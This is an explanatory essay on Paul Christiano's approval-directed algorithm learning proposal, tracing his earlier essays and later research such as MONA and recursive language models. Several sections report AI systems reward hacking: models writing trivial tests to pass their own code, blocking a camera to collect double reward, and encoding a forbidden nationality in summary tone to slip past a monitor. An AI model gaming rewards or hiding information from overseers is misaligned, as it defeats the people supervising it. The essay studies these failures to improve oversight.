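# Paul Christiano's Approval-Directed Algorithm Learning

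## The problem: goals hidden inside an AI's own computation

*Approval-directed algorithm learning* is a short post that Paul Christiano published on 21 February 2016. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people using them want. The post proposes training an AI to carry out long computations by having a reviewer score each step without looking at the final result. "Algorithm learning" here means learning to execute a procedure step by step, as a child learns long division.

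The post is part of a series Christiano began in 2014, and the earlier essays give most of the reasons for caring about the proposal. They describe a kind of AI that has no goals of its own. This raises an awkward question about what such an AI would be doing internally.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano introduced the idea in *Approval directed agents*, a December 2014 essay that is also on the wiki Arbital. Most AI safety work at the time was based on the assumption that advanced AI would pursue goals, and aimed to make those goals agreeable to humans. Christiano asked whether AI needed goals at all.

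In Christiano's example, a human called Hugh is the overseer, meaning the person or AI system that scores actions, and an AI agent called Arthur chooses which actions to take. For each available action a, Arthur estimates V(a), the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Consequences still affect Arthur's choice, but only through Hugh, who tends to rate actions highly when he expects them to turn out well.

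Arthur's behaviour depends heavily on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. He believes that it has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano proposes that Hugh penalise risky behaviour as such and make the ratings reflect the stakes. If Hugh gives 0 to a collapse, 1 to a safe crossing and 0.995 to a needless detour, the detour has the higher expected rating and Arthur takes it.

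Christiano claimed several advantages for agents of this kind. One is that judging an action takes much less work than judging an outcome, which for a powerful AI could mean evaluating the whole future of the universe. *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up from about a year later, argues that the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. In its example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

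Approval-direction also locks in very little of an agent's initial design. If Arthur starts out with a bad decision theory or bad prior beliefs, Arthur can replace them whenever Hugh would approve of the change. Mistakes should be mild too. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur behaves halfheartedly, whereas an agent with a misspecified goal has a reason to hide the error from its users.

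The drawback is that Arthur's decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two parties, since an action has to look good to both. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research, used chess as an example when it covered the essay in 2018. An agent that plays the move Hugh most approves of will probably still lose to Garry Kasparov.

Using Arthur saves Hugh from doing the work himself, mostly because Hugh rarely has to rate anything. Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say, and the Hugh in that prediction can have hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh can also judge very small decisions. For example, he might rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than the move it finally makes. In the 2014 essay, Christiano suggests that if Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and Hugh (hypothetically)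 thinks hard about each one, the whole system can end up much smarter than Hugh. The 2016 proposal recognisably builds on that remark.

### Where the goals could come back

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations are worth running. The obvious way to decide is to run whichever calculation will most improve the prediction, but then Arthur has a goal. As Christiano put it, the apparently approval-directed agent "may have goals after all, on the inside."

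This is an instance of internal optimization, in which a trained system searches for ways to achieve a goal that may not match what its overseer wants. Even a seemingly harmless goal like predicting well can cause problems, because a capable search for high ratings can find undesirable ways of getting them. Christiano's companion post, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, gives the example of a thought process that looks for zero-day exploits, which take advantage of previously undiscovered software flaws, to register maximal approval without earning it.

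Christiano replied that the internal decisions can be approval-directed too. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly, not because it improves the prediction. Christiano argued that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly add up to overall behaviour he approves of, just as steps that each maximise some quantity X add up to behaviour that maximises X.

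Christiano also thought that an internally approval-directed agent could be better than one that maximises Hugh's approval. Hugh might rate a convoluted investment scheme highly only because he misunderstands it. An agent that searches widely for high ratings may well find the scheme and carry it out. An internally approval-directed agent would find it only if some step of its thinking amounted to looking for plans that Hugh misjudges. Hugh would give that step a low rating, which is also why the exploit search fails.

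The argument depends heavily on Hugh being coherent. Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning just as he can misjudge an action, and when Christiano republished the essay in 2018, one reader objected that internal approval seemed only to move Hugh's errors down a level. I think the objection is partly right. Small steps are usually easier to judge than finished plans, so the errors should shrink, but the argument gives no reason to expect them to disappear, and a long chain of individually reasonable steps can still lead to a bad result. Christiano himself told readers of the original essay that his largest concern was whether approval-directed behaviour at a high level would emerge from approval-directed behaviour at a low level. He suspected that it might be more brittle than the goal-directed equivalent.

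*Abstract approval-direction* gives a more careful version of the reply, with two standards that a designer could use for the inner workings of an agent:

- Every internal decision serves the final action. The system makes whichever internal choice leads it to output an action a with a high V(a).
- Every internal decision i has an approval function of its own, Vᵢ, which ranks the options available at that point.

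Christiano preferred separate approval functions wherever designers could implement them, but he did not think that having an agent's internal computation serve the final action was very dangerous. Such an agent has goals inside it, and its designers may have formalised those goals badly, but V will still give a bad action a low score. To do real harm, the mistake would have to cause irreversible trouble inside the agent while it was choosing a single action. The best example he could think of, though he did not take it very seriously, was extortion. Somebody might pressure the AI's memory-management unit into forgetting a critical fact by running many copies of that unit in settings that reward forgetting.

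That defence depends on the finished system choosing its actions by V. If the system is a trained network that has learned a different objective, which merely agreed with V during training, then V no longer rules out the bad actions.

A 2026 essay, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, approaches the same idea differently. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, the family of training schemes that Christiano later built on approval. The essay rejects those schemes but tries to rescue the intuition behind them.) Following a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, it argues that the benefit depends on who evaluates the plan and when. An agent that maximises a human's eventual verdict has a reason to brainwash the human. If the agent instead consults the human's present judgment while it is still planning, the brainwashing plan scores badly and the agent drops it. The essay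 cites human pride as evidence that minds can work like this. A man who admires an honest mentor will often refuse to trick the mentor into thinking him honest, even when he is sure the trick would succeed, because he imagines the mentor being appalled by the plan.

No human can inspect the billions or trillions of plans that such an AI would consider, so the judge inside the agent has to be a learned imitation of a person. The imitation may judge plans differently than the real person would, and it will be of little use for judging ideas that the person could not understand. The essay leaves both problems open. The pride example shows that a generally intelligent mind can contain an internal judge of this sort, but not how to train one into a machine.

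### Does it go all the way down?

If an AI must work out whether Hugh would approve of each decision before making it, it can never start, because working that out also takes decisions. For example, to decide whether Hugh would approve of moving data from one register to another, the AI has to move data between registers.

Christiano answers in the 2014 essay that approval-direction and goals both stop making sense at that level. A chess program moves data between registers because that is the next instruction, not because it believes that doing so will help it win. Above the bare instructions are simple heuristics, which the program follows without reasoning about why they work. A designer or a learning process may have selected a heuristic because it served a goal or led to actions that Hugh would approve of, but the program considers neither when it follows the heuristic.

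This deals with the infinite regress well enough, but it leaves open where the explicit approval should stop. In the early discussion of the essay, one commenter pointed out that trouble arises only if a goal-directed level sits beneath the lowest approval-directed one. Plain instructions at the bottom are harmless, but a powerful learned component there might not be, and by 2016 AI researchers were mostly building powerful learned components.

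### Trained networks

In the 2014 essay, Christiano considered a "black-box" search, which tries out many possible agents and keeps those that behave well, with little insight into how they work. He thought such a search would struggle to produce approval-directed agents. Data on approval is scarce. The designers can't control the inside of the agent, which the search will tend to shape towards maximising whatever measure of approval they used. And agents that maximised approval in the test cases might not do so elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximise their reproductive fitness even though evolution selected them for it. He added that scarce data and failure to generalise would be equally a problem for anyone trying to build an agent with agreeable goals.

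In a note in the 2018 republication, Christiano says he no longer agrees with the conclusions of that section. He evidently wrote the note by 2016, since in it he looks forward to publishing work by the end of that year. By then he thought it likely that a powerful black-box search, or gradient descent, could produce an approval-directed agent. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, and it works by repeatedly making small adjustments to the network's internal numbers in whichever direction improves its score. His main priority had become either handling this setting or working out exactly what the obstacles were.

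The note reports a change of view without arguing for it. *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes the difficulty more specifically. Gradient methods start from the behaviour the designer wants and adjust the internals to produce it, so in a sense they inherently optimise outward behaviour. Christiano asked whether user feedback could adjust the internal processes instead. He also asked whether existing training methods could produce manipulative behaviour at all, or whether that would take explicit strategic reasoning, which designers might confine to a separate module. He had no theory of how the properties of a system built from approval-directed parts would follow from the properties of the parts.

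One commenter on the 2018 republication called internal approval "not really relevant for prosaic AGI". Prosaic AGI is generally intelligent AI built by roughly existing methods, such as reinforcement learning on neural networks. For safety, the commenter relied on an overseer smarter than the process that proposes the actions. Christiano had already pursued this approach in ALBA, his February 2016 scheme for training a series of increasingly capable overseers. The *Alignment Newsletter* still listed internal goal-seeking among the main issues with approval-directed agents in 2018.

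### Learning to execute a procedure

The 2016 post addresses the practical problem of how to train a system to carry out a procedure when nobody can check the results or supply an existing implementation for it to copy. The post itself says little about hidden goals.

Two systems from that period show why this was a gap. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind connected a neural network (the "controller") to an external memory, a table of numbers that the network could read from and write to as it worked. Every read and write was a smooth mathematical operation, so gradient descent could train the whole system at once. The system learned simple algorithms, such as copying and sorting sequences, from examples of inputs paired with correct outputs, so somebody had to know the correct outputs.

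Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas, also at DeepMind, took a different approach in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015). At each step, their network took its surroundings and the program it was running as input and chose which subprogram to call next. To add two numbers, it moved pointers around a scratch pad and wrote down digits and carries, as a schoolchild would. It learned from execution traces, complete records of the calls made in a correct run. The network therefore didn't have to infer the procedure from its answers, but someone already needed a working procedure to produce the traces.

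Christiano's proposal keeps the general design, in which a trained model, the controller, reads the current state of a computation and picks the next operation, while an external memory stores whatever the computation needs to keep. The proposal changes the source of the training signal. A person may be able to tell whether the next step in a long computation is sensible without knowing the right answer or having a program that would find it.

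The safety motive comes mostly from the surrounding essays. If a system thinks through explicit operations on a memory that people can read, a reviewer can score the thinking directly, which is the kind of feedback on internal processes that Christiano had been asking for. But the controller is still a neural network, and the reviewer scores the operations it chooses, not the arithmetic it uses to choose them, so a search for the wrong thing could still happen within a single step.

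## Training by scoring each step of a computation

Suppose a controller has to add up the travel expenses in ten thousand scanned receipts, many of them ambiguous. At each step, called a transition, it takes in the current state of the computation and an observation, such as the next receipt or the contents of a memory location. It then produces a new state and an action, such as writing a number to memory. To improve, it needs feedback on its transitions, which can come from three sources.

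The final result can provide a training signal only if someone knows the correct answer, and a single score at the end of a long run gives little indication of which step went wrong. Training on step-by-step records of correct runs, as with the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, provides feedback on every step, but it requires a program that already does the task.

Christiano's reviewer scores how sensible a single transition is. For example, the controller might read "taxi, €14.20" and add 14.20 to the running total. The reviewer doesn't need the answer or the program to score this step, and doesn't see what the controller does afterwards, including the total it reports.

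### The end-to-end and greedy objectives

End-to-end training looks for the controller that maximises

J_end(θ) = E[ R(y) ]

Here θ stands for the controller's adjustable parameters, y is the output of a complete run, R(y) is the score of that output, and E is the average over tasks and any randomness in the run. Every transition can affect y, so training pushes each one towards whatever raises R(y), including through its effect on later transitions.

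Greedy training maximises

J_greedy(θ) = E[ A(s, o, s′, a) ], with (s, o) drawn from D and (s′, a) produced by the controller π_θ

The state before the transition is s, the observation is o, the new state is s′ and the action is a. A is the reviewer's score for the transition, π_θ is the controller with parameters θ, and D is a collection of situations from the controller's earlier runs. Training treats D as fixed while it updates θ. It therefore doesn't reward a transition for leading to situations where later transitions will score well. Because the objective is an average over single transitions, the reviewer can score just a random sample of them.

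Training can score each step without being greedy (judging each step only by its own score). If training maximised the sum of the reviewer's scores over a whole run, a controller could score higher overall by taking a mediocre step that set up several highly rated ones.

### Memory location 1724

The taxi receipt is an easy transition to score. It is harder to say whether Christiano's example, "Write the current input to memory location 1724," is a good step.

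The reviewer can't tell whether this input is worth keeping without knowing what the controller has worked out so far. By default, a neural network stores the state of its computation as a long list of numbers that a person can't interpret.

Even a reviewer who could read the state would not know how to score the write, because its value depends on how the controller will use location 1724 later. Storing an exchange rate there is useful if the controller will read that location as the current exchange rate, but it ruins the computation if the controller will read it as the running total. End-to-end training adjusts the writing and the reading together until they agree, and any convention that produces the right answers will do. Greedy training can't do this, since no credit passes from the reading step back to the writing step. The reviewer would have to know the controller's conventions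 in advance, and they are still changing while it learns.

So the proposal has two requirements:

- The state must be comprehensible, so that the reviewer can see what the computation has established and what it still has to do.
- The parts of the state must have fixed meanings, which don't depend on what the controller happens to do with them.

If location 1724 is labeled "total of the receipts read so far, in euros", then after a first receipt for €14.20, writing 14.20 there is right and writing an exchange rate is wrong, whatever later steps do. A later step that misreads the label gets its own low score. To meet both requirements, Christiano wrote the state in natural language, because people already agree on what its words mean.

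Fixed meanings also matter for safety, because a controller that can develop its own conventions can store information where the reviewer won't find it. Ordinary training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea of Christiano's 2014 essay into a training method and tested it, partly on language models. The name is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at step i learns to take the action that maximises

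r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over all later steps j

where r is the reward for an action in a given state and γ is a discount factor that can shrink the weight of distant rewards. MONA drops the sum and puts the overseer's judgment in its place:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Christiano's greedy objective is the special case with no immediate reward. All the deliberate foresight comes from approval, which the overseer has to give without observing what the action leads to.

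The paper includes a theorem about each kind of agent's control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to something that counts towards its score. Such paths run through every later state and reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but only through the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval in MONA. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by arranging later states, though it still gains by making its current action look good to the overseer.

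The experiments were designed to provoke reward hacking that takes more than one step. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action.

In one task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Training rewarded the first step for valid and correct tests, but not for thoroughness. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but scored higher on a separate set of good tests, as expected if the ordinary model earned its extra reward by cheating. The setting is somewhat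 artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to act as a bad programmer. Without that prompt, it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

### The loan task

The second task comes closest to the problem of memory location 1724. The model read an invented loan application, wrote a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, and then used only the summary to decide whether to lend. A second model penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

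A model could score higher by cheating, which here meant using the applicant's nationality. The "correct" decision was always to give Welsh applicants the loan and refuse English ones. Deciding by whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the same answer only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

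The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4, close to perfect, while its summaries almost never triggered a penalty. Farquhar and colleagues then swapped the nationalities on otherwise identical applications, and its performance fell sharply. The summaries had been conveying the applicant's nationality, the forbidden fact, through their tone. One application came from a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was listed as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was listed as English.

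The MONA model scored roughly 0.4, which is what an honest model could score, and swapping nationalities made no difference. Training did not reward its summaries for the decisions they led to, so the model had no incentive to encode extra information in their wording.

Further tests suggest how the ordinary model's code developed. Early in training, a frozen copy of Gemini made the decisions nearly as well as the model itself, so the summaries at that stage had a tone that any reader would respond to. Later the model did better than the frozen copy, evidently because training had given its two steps a shared convention that an outsider read less well. In another run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. The researchers suspect that it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality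 before this training began. That would mean a system can learn to hide its reasoning even without a penalty for stating it openly.

I think this is good evidence that greedy training doesn't create this kind of private code. It is weaker evidence that greedy scores can teach a difficult skill, because the penalty almost never applied and the model could learn little from it about writing summaries.

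### Approval must not come from outcomes

Trying to make approval more accurate by checking what would happen next can bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues found this on the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The trained model learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen model towards the profitable decision, even though training was still greedy and the trained model couldn't coordinate with its own later step.

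This supports Christiano's condition that the reviewer score a step without looking at the result. Scoring by results rewards whatever produces good results, including influences that the reviewer would reject. Forecasts can have the same problem. If an overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would do, traders might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve a trick without knowing it.

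In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied the quality of approval. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect twice the reward. The researchers based approval on how well a perfectly behaved agent would do from each position, then added varying amounts of random noise. Fully greedy agents, which don't plan ahead, avoided blocking the camera. Agents allowed to plan further ahead started blocking it again, but when approval was very noisy, agents needed some planning to finish the task at all.

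Heath (2026) re-examined this environment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data the original team released, ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and MONA with 0.0%, and MONA agents did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the published result using its own data, without a new training run.

Heath's new experiment replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour or to hacking, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. Heath points out that an agent has few chances to cheat if it fails at nearly everything. So the experiment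 doesn't establish whether a learned overseer is safe, or whether longer training would make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

### Step rewards in today's reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models also give rewards for individual steps, called process rewards, but this training only partly resembles Christiano's proposal. They often combine step scores with a reward for the final answer, and they usually let later rewards reinforce earlier steps. According to a reply under Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA*, whether to reward individual steps and whether to let later rewards reinforce earlier ones are separate choices, so a developer can do both.

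In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used human labels to train a model to score the steps of mathematical solutions, then used its scores to train language models. With the standard method, which credits each step with the sum of later scores, training collapsed almost immediately. Steps that only discussed how to approach a problem scored well, so the language models learned to produce those steps without solving anything. Crediting each step with the lowest later score worked much better, and the best model also received some rewards for correct final answers.

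Both methods look ahead, so neither is greedy. Greedy training would have stopped the scores for empty talk from accumulating, but a greedy model would still have learned to produce it if the scorer preferred it to an honest attempt at a solution.

Rewarding only the steps can work well when a reference solution exists. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only steps that matched the reference solution gave 63.7% correct answers, compared with 53.8% for rewarding only the answer and between 49.3% and 61.1% for mixtures of the two. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model and 60% for a mixture of mostly step rewards. Individual steps could match the reference even when the full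 solution was contradictory. The feedback was also closer to an algorithm's trace than to a reviewer's judgment, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence about tasks for which nobody has a solution.

### What greedy scoring does for safety

Greedy training removes the incentive to use one step to set up a reward at a later one. It seems not only to keep an agent from discovering such plans, but also to remove them from an agent that already follows them. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train an agent that initially always blocked the camera, and training removed the habit about as quickly as it had taught the intended behaviour from scratch.

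Greedy training does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the MONA model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which needs no earlier preparation. Recent work suggests that such tricks are common. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot whose replies each received a score learned habits such as asking several questions in one reply. Its scores kept rising after a separate measure of its quality had begun to fall. That training pooled the scores over whole conversations, but greedy training would not stop a habit that raises the score of the reply where it occurs.

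Smaller steps are easier to judge, and each can do less damage. This favours Christiano's setting, where a step might be a single write to memory, whereas a modern agent's step might be a page of code. But a highly capable agent might need very small steps, and nobody knows how small they would have to be.

The reviewer also doesn't see what happens inside a step, where the network could still be searching for something the reviewer would object to. Christiano's argument that internal decisions can be approval-directed applies to the decisions the controller writes out as transitions, but not to the computation inside the network that makes them.

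The theorem about incentives doesn't fill this gap, because it describes what training rewards, and a network can acquire goals that differ from its reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. An agent might reason about its own goals and take a single, respectable-looking action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Training would give the agent no incentive to do this, but might still select an agent that does. A hack that takes many steps could also happen to look good to the overseer at each one. Removing the incentive still helps, because an agent is less likely to find an elaborate scheme by accident than when training is searching for one.

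A greedy agent misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that expert observers took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A greedy agent would probably never have learned this move, because the overseer would have scored it badly.

Greedy agents can still surpass their overseers. Suppose approval measures exactly how much reward a human expert would go on to collect after each possible action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which always picks the action with the highest approval does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step. If approval instead measures the reward that would follow under optimal play, the agent acts optimally. A real overseer can only estimate these values, and the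 estimates are most likely to be wrong for unfamiliar strategies.

One remedy is to let the agent explain an action before the overseer scores it. An overseer who had heard the case for Move 37 might have approved it. But this would also reward the agent for learning which explanations persuade the overseer, whether or not they are true.

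## A computing model whose states are written in plain language

A reviewer can score single steps only if the state of the computation is readable and its parts keep fixed meanings. Christiano designed a computing model with both properties and called it annotated functional programming. A functional program builds new values from old ones without changing the old ones. In Christiano's version, every value is a short expression in ordinary language.

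### The parts of the machine

The machine stores everything as terms. A term is a phrase with gaps, called a template, together with a pointer from each gap to another term. For example, a list of three receipts, for a taxi, a hotel and a lunch, has the template "the list with first element __ and remaining elements __". The first gap points to the taxi receipt. The second points to another term with the same template, which holds the hotel receipt and points to a third such term, which holds the lunch receipt and points to "the empty list".

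The controller sees a view of the term in which a numbered token replaces each pointer, such as "the list with first element #1 and remaining elements #2". The view is this short even for a list of three million receipts. To make a new term, the controller writes a constructor, a phrase containing tokens from its view, such as "What is the length of #2?", and the machine replaces the tokens with the corresponding pointers. This lets the controller ask about an object, or pass it along, without having looked at it.

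Each computation has one question to answer. The controller sees that question and between five and seven registers, which are slots that hold one term each. It chooses among five actions:

- No-op does nothing.
- Clear empties a register.
- Examine follows a token and puts the term behind it in a register.
- Query asks a new question. The machine starts a separate computation to answer it, while the current one waits, and then puts the answer in a register.
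- Return gives an answer and ends the computation.

The same controller runs every computation, so a query amounts to the controller calling itself on a smaller problem.

Christiano also published a rough prototype of a similar machine, *dwimmer*, with commands to view, ask and reply. It has no trained controller and can do essentially nothing until people have filled a database with rules for answering questions. A user who dislikes a step can delete the rule that produced it and supply a better command.

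### Counting three receipts

Suppose the question is "What is the length of #1?", where #1 is the list of receipts. The controller can answer it in four steps.

| Step | What the controller sees | Action | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question, with all registers empty | Examine #1 | The controller knows nothing about #1 yet, so it makes sense to look |
| 2 | The question, and A: "#1 is the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3" | Query: "What is the length of #3?" | #3 is the rest of the list, and its length would help |
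| 3 | The question, A, and B: "The length of #3 is 2" | Query: "What is 2 + 1?" | A list is one longer than its remaining elements |
| 4 | The question, A, B, and C: "2 + 1 is 3" | Return: "The length of #1 is 3" | The answer follows from A, B and C |

At step 2, a poor controller might request the length of #2. The reviewer would give this a low score, because #2 is a single receipt. At step 3, the reviewer assumes that #3 has two elements, because the steps of the computation that produced this result are scored separately.

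That computation began with the question "What is the length of #1?", where #1 now stood for the list of two receipts, and went through the same four steps. The computation below it did the same for the list containing only the lunch. At the bottom, the controller examined the empty list and returned 0. If each addition takes a single step, the run has 17 transitions, and a list of n receipts takes 5n + 2. The views stay the same length as the list grows.

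Each register entry in the table records what it is about. If B held only "2", a reviewer who hadn't seen the previous step would have to guess what there were two of.

### What the machine can compute

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split hard questions among many people, gives two reasons in its overview *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* to think that this restricted machine's pointers and recursive calls are enough for any computation. One is that the machine's design is close to Scheme, a small programming language. A standard exercise in Scheme is to write a Scheme interpreter in Scheme itself, and Ought expects that a version without definitions and assignments would carry over easily.

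The other reason is that the machine can simulate a Turing machine, the simple device used to define what is computable. A Turing machine reads one symbol on a long tape, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one place. The controller could store the tape as "the tape with symbol 1 under the head, #1 to the left and #2 to the right", and each step would then fit in a few short expressions. To move right, for example, it would examine #2 and build a new term of the same form.

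Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, worked out how far small views can go for language models that call themselves. Let S be the amount of text the model can see at once, with S at least as large as the problem statement. They proved that recursive calls of unlimited depth let the model solve any problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in S:

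TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞, ∞)

RM is the set of problems a recursive model can solve within given limits on how much it sees at once, how deep its calls go and how much it outputs in total. A model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence of length S can solve only problems that take at most roughly S² time. Recursion reduces how much the model must see at once, but the calls may have to nest exponentially deep and may repeat the same work many times.

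These results give little evidence about whether a reviewer could judge the steps. In a simulated Turing machine, the reviewer can check that the controller followed the rule for symbol 1 in state 7, but can't tell from what is visible why that table of rules finds the cheapest flight. Christiano's proposal needs a way to split the work so that each step makes sense to a person, and universality doesn't guarantee that one exists.

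### From correct steps to a correct answer

The main attraction of the model is that correctness is local. Consider one computation and suppose that:

1. every query it made received a correct answer;
2. the reviewer approved each of its steps and made no error in doing so;
3. terms never change, so anything true when it entered a register is still true when the controller uses it.

Then the answer it returns is correct, as the reviewer understands the words. The argument applies first to computations that made no queries, then to the computations that relied on them, and so on up to the original question. No one needs to see more than one view at a time.

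In a machine with numbered memory cells, a stored value can go out of date while the program runs. Suppose a cell holds the total of the receipts read so far. Once the controller reads another receipt, any part of the program that uses the cell before the next write gets a wrong total. By contrast, a plain-language statement such as "the total of the first two receipts is €131.20" stays true however many receipts follow.

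Christiano avoids changeable memory because every program that uses it has its own expectations about how its parts will use each cell, and the controller would have to know them from the start. To answer a question, the controller needs only an ordinary sense of what is accurate and helpful. Ought makes a similar point about human workers. It is easy to tell a worker to return whatever will most help the person who asked, but the instruction becomes unclear if the worker's changes can affect distant parts of the work without passing through that person.

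### Where the argument runs out

The conclusion holds only if the computation finishes. A controller asked for the length of #1 could query "What is the length of #1?" and return whatever comes back. The answer would be correct if it ever arrived, but the query starts a new computation that does the same thing, and so on without end. A controller could also fill its registers with true but useless facts. The reviewer therefore has to score whether a step is helpful as well as whether it is correct, and helpfulness depends more on the rest of the computation than correctness does.

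In the receipts example, asking for the length of #3 is useful because the controller will add one to the reply. A half-trained controller that doesn't add one wouldn't benefit from asking. This is a weaker form of the coordination problem with memory location 1724. The reply will be true whatever the controller does with it, but to score the query, the reviewer has to assume that the controller will use the reply competently.

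That is easy when there is one obvious plan. But a controller can also count a list by splitting it in half, and if it kept switching between the two plans, it could take reasonable-looking steps indefinitely. The registers hold no history, so the reviewer might never notice. Ought describes a budget that would expose some of this waste. Each computation starts with a limited number of calls, gives some to each query and gets back whatever the query didn't use. If the view included the remaining budget, the reviewer could give a lower rating to a detour that used many calls.

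Budgets don't help with a bad plan that looks good at every step. Ought worries that a large computation could fail without anyone making a visible mistake, because "no one can see the big picture". It suggests a command that turns the whole tree of questions into a data structure that further queries can inspect. But understanding a huge computation through small views is a hard problem of the same kind, and Ought acknowledges that the command might be useful only if the system is already good at this.

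Ordinary language is also ambiguous. "Is #4 a business expense?" may mean one thing under tax law and another under company policy. If the computation that asks the question uses one meaning and the computation that answers it uses the other, every step can look right and the total will still be wrong. The locality argument depends on every step using the same meaning, which is harder to maintain with several reviewers. Pointers partly fix this, because a query can be phrased as "Is #4 a business expense in the sense of #5?", where #5 leads to the full definition.

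Some work may not split into readable pieces. The machine could represent a scanned receipt as "the image with top half #1 and bottom half #2", and so on down to single pixels. But it is hard to imagine a chain of short sentences that explains why a smudge is a 7. A practical system would probably leave such judgments to a separate trained component, whose workings the reviewer can't read.

It is less clear how the model would handle difficult abstract thought. Christiano once guessed that a tree of people ten levels deep, each working for a day and able to consult ten others, could start without knowing calculus and arrive at general relativity. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. One reader replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus. A controller limited to a handful of sentences can use much less information than a person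 working for a day.

### Language models that call themselves

Christiano described the controller's job as taking in five to seven sentences and producing five to seven sentences in response. This was a serious obstacle in 2016 because no trained system could do it reliably across ordinary topics. Language models now read and write short passages routinely, and they already contain most of the information that *dwimmer*'s users had to supply by hand. The remaining difficulty is getting good results from long chains of such steps, and researchers have begun to test structures much like Christiano's.

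*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that, like Christiano's, uses pointers, partial views and recursive calls. It stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only basic information about the text, such as its length and opening words, and writes code to look at parts of it or to call a language model on them. It also receives only short extracts of the results.

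For GPT-5, recursive calls helped most on questions that require comparing nearly every pair of entries in a dataset. The model scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the data directly. It scored 43.9 when the data was in a variable but it could make no further model calls, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 with three levels. Recursion mattered less for questions whose answers lay in a few of 1,000 documents. The recursive system scored 91.3 on these, while OpenCode, an existing coding agent that had the documents in a file, scored 94.0. Access to the text without having to read all of it was evidently enough for that task.

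Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can be bad at choosing its own queries. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6% when it used the recursive system, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. After the researchers added hints about how to divide up the problems, those scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on basic tasks until they added a warning against this to its instructions. These are failures of usefulness, which is the part of the reviewer's job that the locality argument doesn't cover.

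The system differs from Christiano's in two ways that matter to a reviewer: its variables can change, and a single step may be a program that launches many calls. Scoring such a step means reviewing code.

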